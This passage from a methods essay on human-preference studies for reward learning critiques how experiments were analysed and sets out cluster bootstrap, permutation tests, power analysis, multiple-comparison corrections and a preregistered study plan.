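An *ordinal mixed model* avoids both problems. It assumes that each person's preference has a strength on a continuous scale, and that the person reports the category containing that strength. The model uses the data to estimate the boundaries between categories, the effect of the group, and the differences among people and among clip pairs.

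### Testing the inferred rewards

The only evidence that the inferred rewards improved is the set of curves that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew by dividing each group's answers into random portions ten times.

Dividing each group's answers in the training experiment into portions of about 47 gives ten portions per division and, over ten divisions, 100 inferred rewards. All 100 come from the same ten people. They vary because each division groups the answers differently, but this variation doesn't measure how the results would differ with ten other people. If one careful participant greatly improves the group's data, that person's answers appear in all ten divisions. A significance test on the 100 rewards would repeat the mistake of treating answers as people, and adding divisions would further inflate the apparent precision.

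To include the variation between people, a researcher can resample the participants:

1. Draw ten people at random from the intervention group, allowing the same person to come up more than once, and keep all the answers of each person drawn. Do the same for the control group.
2. Infer a reward function from each of the two new datasets, using the target preference model.
3. Train a policy on each reward function and calculate its normalised return.
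4. Record the difference between the two returns.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

This is a *cluster bootstrap*. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a study of repeated diagnostic tests on pigs, contrasts it with a hierarchical version that also resamples the observations within each subject. If both groups judged the same sets of clips, the researcher should resample the sets instead and include both people who judged each set drawn.

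The procedure takes little compute on a small grid, where a computer can find the best policy quickly. For a robot or a language model, thousands of training runs may be impractical. The researcher could then resample people for the conformity scores and train only a few policies, which would give much weaker evidence about the policies.

Ten people are also too few for a reliable bootstrap. For a simple average, the interval would be about 18% too narrow. A bootstrap draw of ten people also contains only six or seven different people on average, so the new dataset covers about 325 of the original 500 clip pairs. A reward inferred from it may be worse for that reason alone.

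A test that swaps people between groups avoids this loss. The researcher chooses, for each set of clips, whether to swap the two people, and then infers both groups' rewards again from the resulting data. Ten sets allow 1,024 combinations, and every combination still covers all 500 pairs. The p-value is the share of combinations that produce a difference at least as large as the one between the original groups. The test requires only 1,024 inferred rewards because each possible dataset appears in two combinations, once for each group.

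In an average of normalised returns, one failed policy can outweigh dozens of small improvements. Near-optimal policies all score between 0.9 and 1, while the failed partial-return policy in the 2022 study scored −12.7. Reporting only the share of policies above 0.9 avoids this problem but treats a score of 0.89 as a complete failure. A reasonable compromise is to raise every score below −1 to −1 before averaging, provided the researcher decides this in advance.

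### How many people a study needs

*Power* is the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the results of their display experiment to choose the size of their training experiment. They divided the display experiment's answers into portions and found that 500 answers was the smallest size at which the intervention group's answers were always at least 100 times as likely as the control group's under the target model.

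Using earlier data was sensible, but the method has three weaknesses. First, with 500 answers, a difference of only 0.009 in average loss makes one dataset 100 times as likely as another. Second, displaying the scores had a large effect, and rewording a question would probably have a smaller one. Third, and most important, the display experiment's answers came from about 40 or more people per group, and 500 answers drawn from all of them are more informative than 500 answers from ten people.

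By a rough calculation, a study with ten people per group has 80% power to detect a 17-point gain in accuracy if average accuracy is about 65%, each person answers 50 questions, and the within-person correlation is 0.05. If the correlation is 0.2, the smallest gain it can detect with that power is 29 points. To detect a 10-point gain, the researcher would need 26 people per group at the lower correlation and 78 at the higher one.

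Estimating power for more complicated analyses requires simulation. *Social threat avoidance depends on action-outcome predictability* fitted a mixed model to earlier data and used it to generate choices for artificial participants. It repeated this 1,000 times for each possible sample size and took the share of significant results as the estimated power. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* (Kumle, Võ and Draschkow, 2021) is a guide to this approach, and *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* shows how to vary the numbers of people and items together.

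A simulation for planning a test of inferred rewards must include every step of each artificial study: generating people's choices, inferring the rewards, training the policies and running the final test. The simulation should also cover several levels of variation between people, since a small pilot study cannot estimate that variation well.

The simulation can also reveal a *ceiling effect*. Knox and colleagues found that about 180 choices were enough for either preference model to produce near-optimal driving every time. A comparison using that many choices would show no benefit from any intervention, however well it worked. It is better to infer rewards from smaller datasets, with which the control group would succeed about half the time. Conformity can also reach a ceiling, as it may have for regret in the space game.

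### Several outcomes and no significant difference

The delivery experiments had ten combinations of intervention and target model, and the researchers tested each for both cross-entropy and accuracy. If no intervention had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 40% with ten tests and 64% with 20. The real chance would be between these two figures, because both scores come from the same answers.

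Dandekar and colleagues corrected for multiple tests with the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Muslimani and colleagues compared several methods and used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results instead of the chance of having any. If a study has one main question, the researcher can also name a single primary outcome in advance and treat the other outcomes as supporting evidence.

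A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect, but we can calculate the size for the display experiment from the printed statistics. Dividing the Mann-Whitney statistic by the number of possible pairs of answers, one from each group, shows that an answer from the partial-return group had a lower loss than one from the control group about 69% of the time. For regret, the figure was 64%. With no effect, it would be 50%. Reporting this figure with an interval that allows for clustering would be more informative than "p < 0.01".

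A large p-value is not evidence that two groups are the same. In the space game, the regret lessons made no visible difference to accuracy (p = 0.942). If all the answers were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 6 points worse to 5 better. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, it would run from roughly 11 points worse to 11 better. The lessons may have had no effect, but the data are compatible with a larger gain than the regret lessons achieved in the delivery game.

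To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher can use an *equivalence test*. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as 5 points, and then checks whether the 90% interval for the effect lies entirely between −5 and +5. This takes a large sample. For the regret lessons, 80% power would require more than 90 people per group at a correlation of 0.05 and nearly 300 at 0.2. *ManyBabies 3* planned to use Bayes factors where its hypotheses predicted no effect. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit no effect with how well they fit a stated range of effects.

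### A plan for one study

The training experiment combined the partial-return lesson with the question about the "score so far". A study with two groups could separate their effects.

All participants learn the delivery game's rewards and take the quiz. The researcher then randomly assigns those who pass to two groups. One group receives the lesson in partial return, while the other spends the same amount of time on practice drives. Both groups then answer the question "Which path has the highest score so far?"

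The 500 clip pairs are divided into ten sets of 50. Every set includes early arrivals and early crashes, which partial return requires. Eight people in each group judge each set, for a total of 80 people per group. This is enough to detect a 10-point gain in accuracy even if the within-person correlation is 0.2. At the $7.50 per person that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid, the 160 participants would cost $1,200 before platform fees.

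The researcher divides each group into eight batches of ten people, one from each set, and uses the partial-return model to infer one reward function from each batch. The primary outcome is the difference between the groups in average normalised return, with scores below −1 set to −1. Before recruitment, the researcher runs a simulation to check that batches from the control group would produce near-optimal driving about half the time. If they would do so almost always, the researcher uses fewer of each person's answers.

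To compute the interval, the computer repeats the following steps 2,000 times. For each set in each group, it draws eight people with replacement from those who judged that set. It deals them into new batches that each still cover all 500 clip pairs, infers the rewards again, and records the difference in average return. This requires inferring 32,000 rewards, which is manageable on a ten-by-ten grid.

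The secondary outcomes are the lesson's effects on the weight people give to partial return and the weight they give to the change in state value. The mixed model estimates both effects, and the researcher multiplies each p-value by two. If the model fails to fit, the researcher first removes the clip-pair term, then stops letting the weight on the change in state value vary between people. If it still fails, the researcher estimates both weights separately for each person and compares the groups' averages.

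**Missing and uncertain answers.** The analysis includes every randomised participant who answered at least one question. Reward inference excludes "can't tell" answers, but the paper reports how many each group gave. A second analysis leaves out people who failed an attention check unrelated to the delivery game.

**Decision rule.** The smallest difference in normalised return that matters is 0.1. If the 95% interval lies entirely above zero, the researcher concludes that the lesson improved the inferred rewards, and reports whether the improvement could be smaller than 0.1. If the 90% interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the researcher concludes that any difference is too small to matter. A result that meets both conditions is a real gain, but too small to matter. If neither condition is met and the 95% interval does not lie entirely below zero, the result is inconclusive.

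**Preregistration.** Before collecting data, the researcher publishes a dated copy of this plan, along with analysis code that has already run on simulated answers. The released data include an anonymous ID for each participant so that others can also resample by participant.

The lesson may well move people's choices toward partial return even though the interval for the returns includes zero. If so, the abstract should say that the lesson changed how people answered but that its effect on the inferred rewards remains uncertain.
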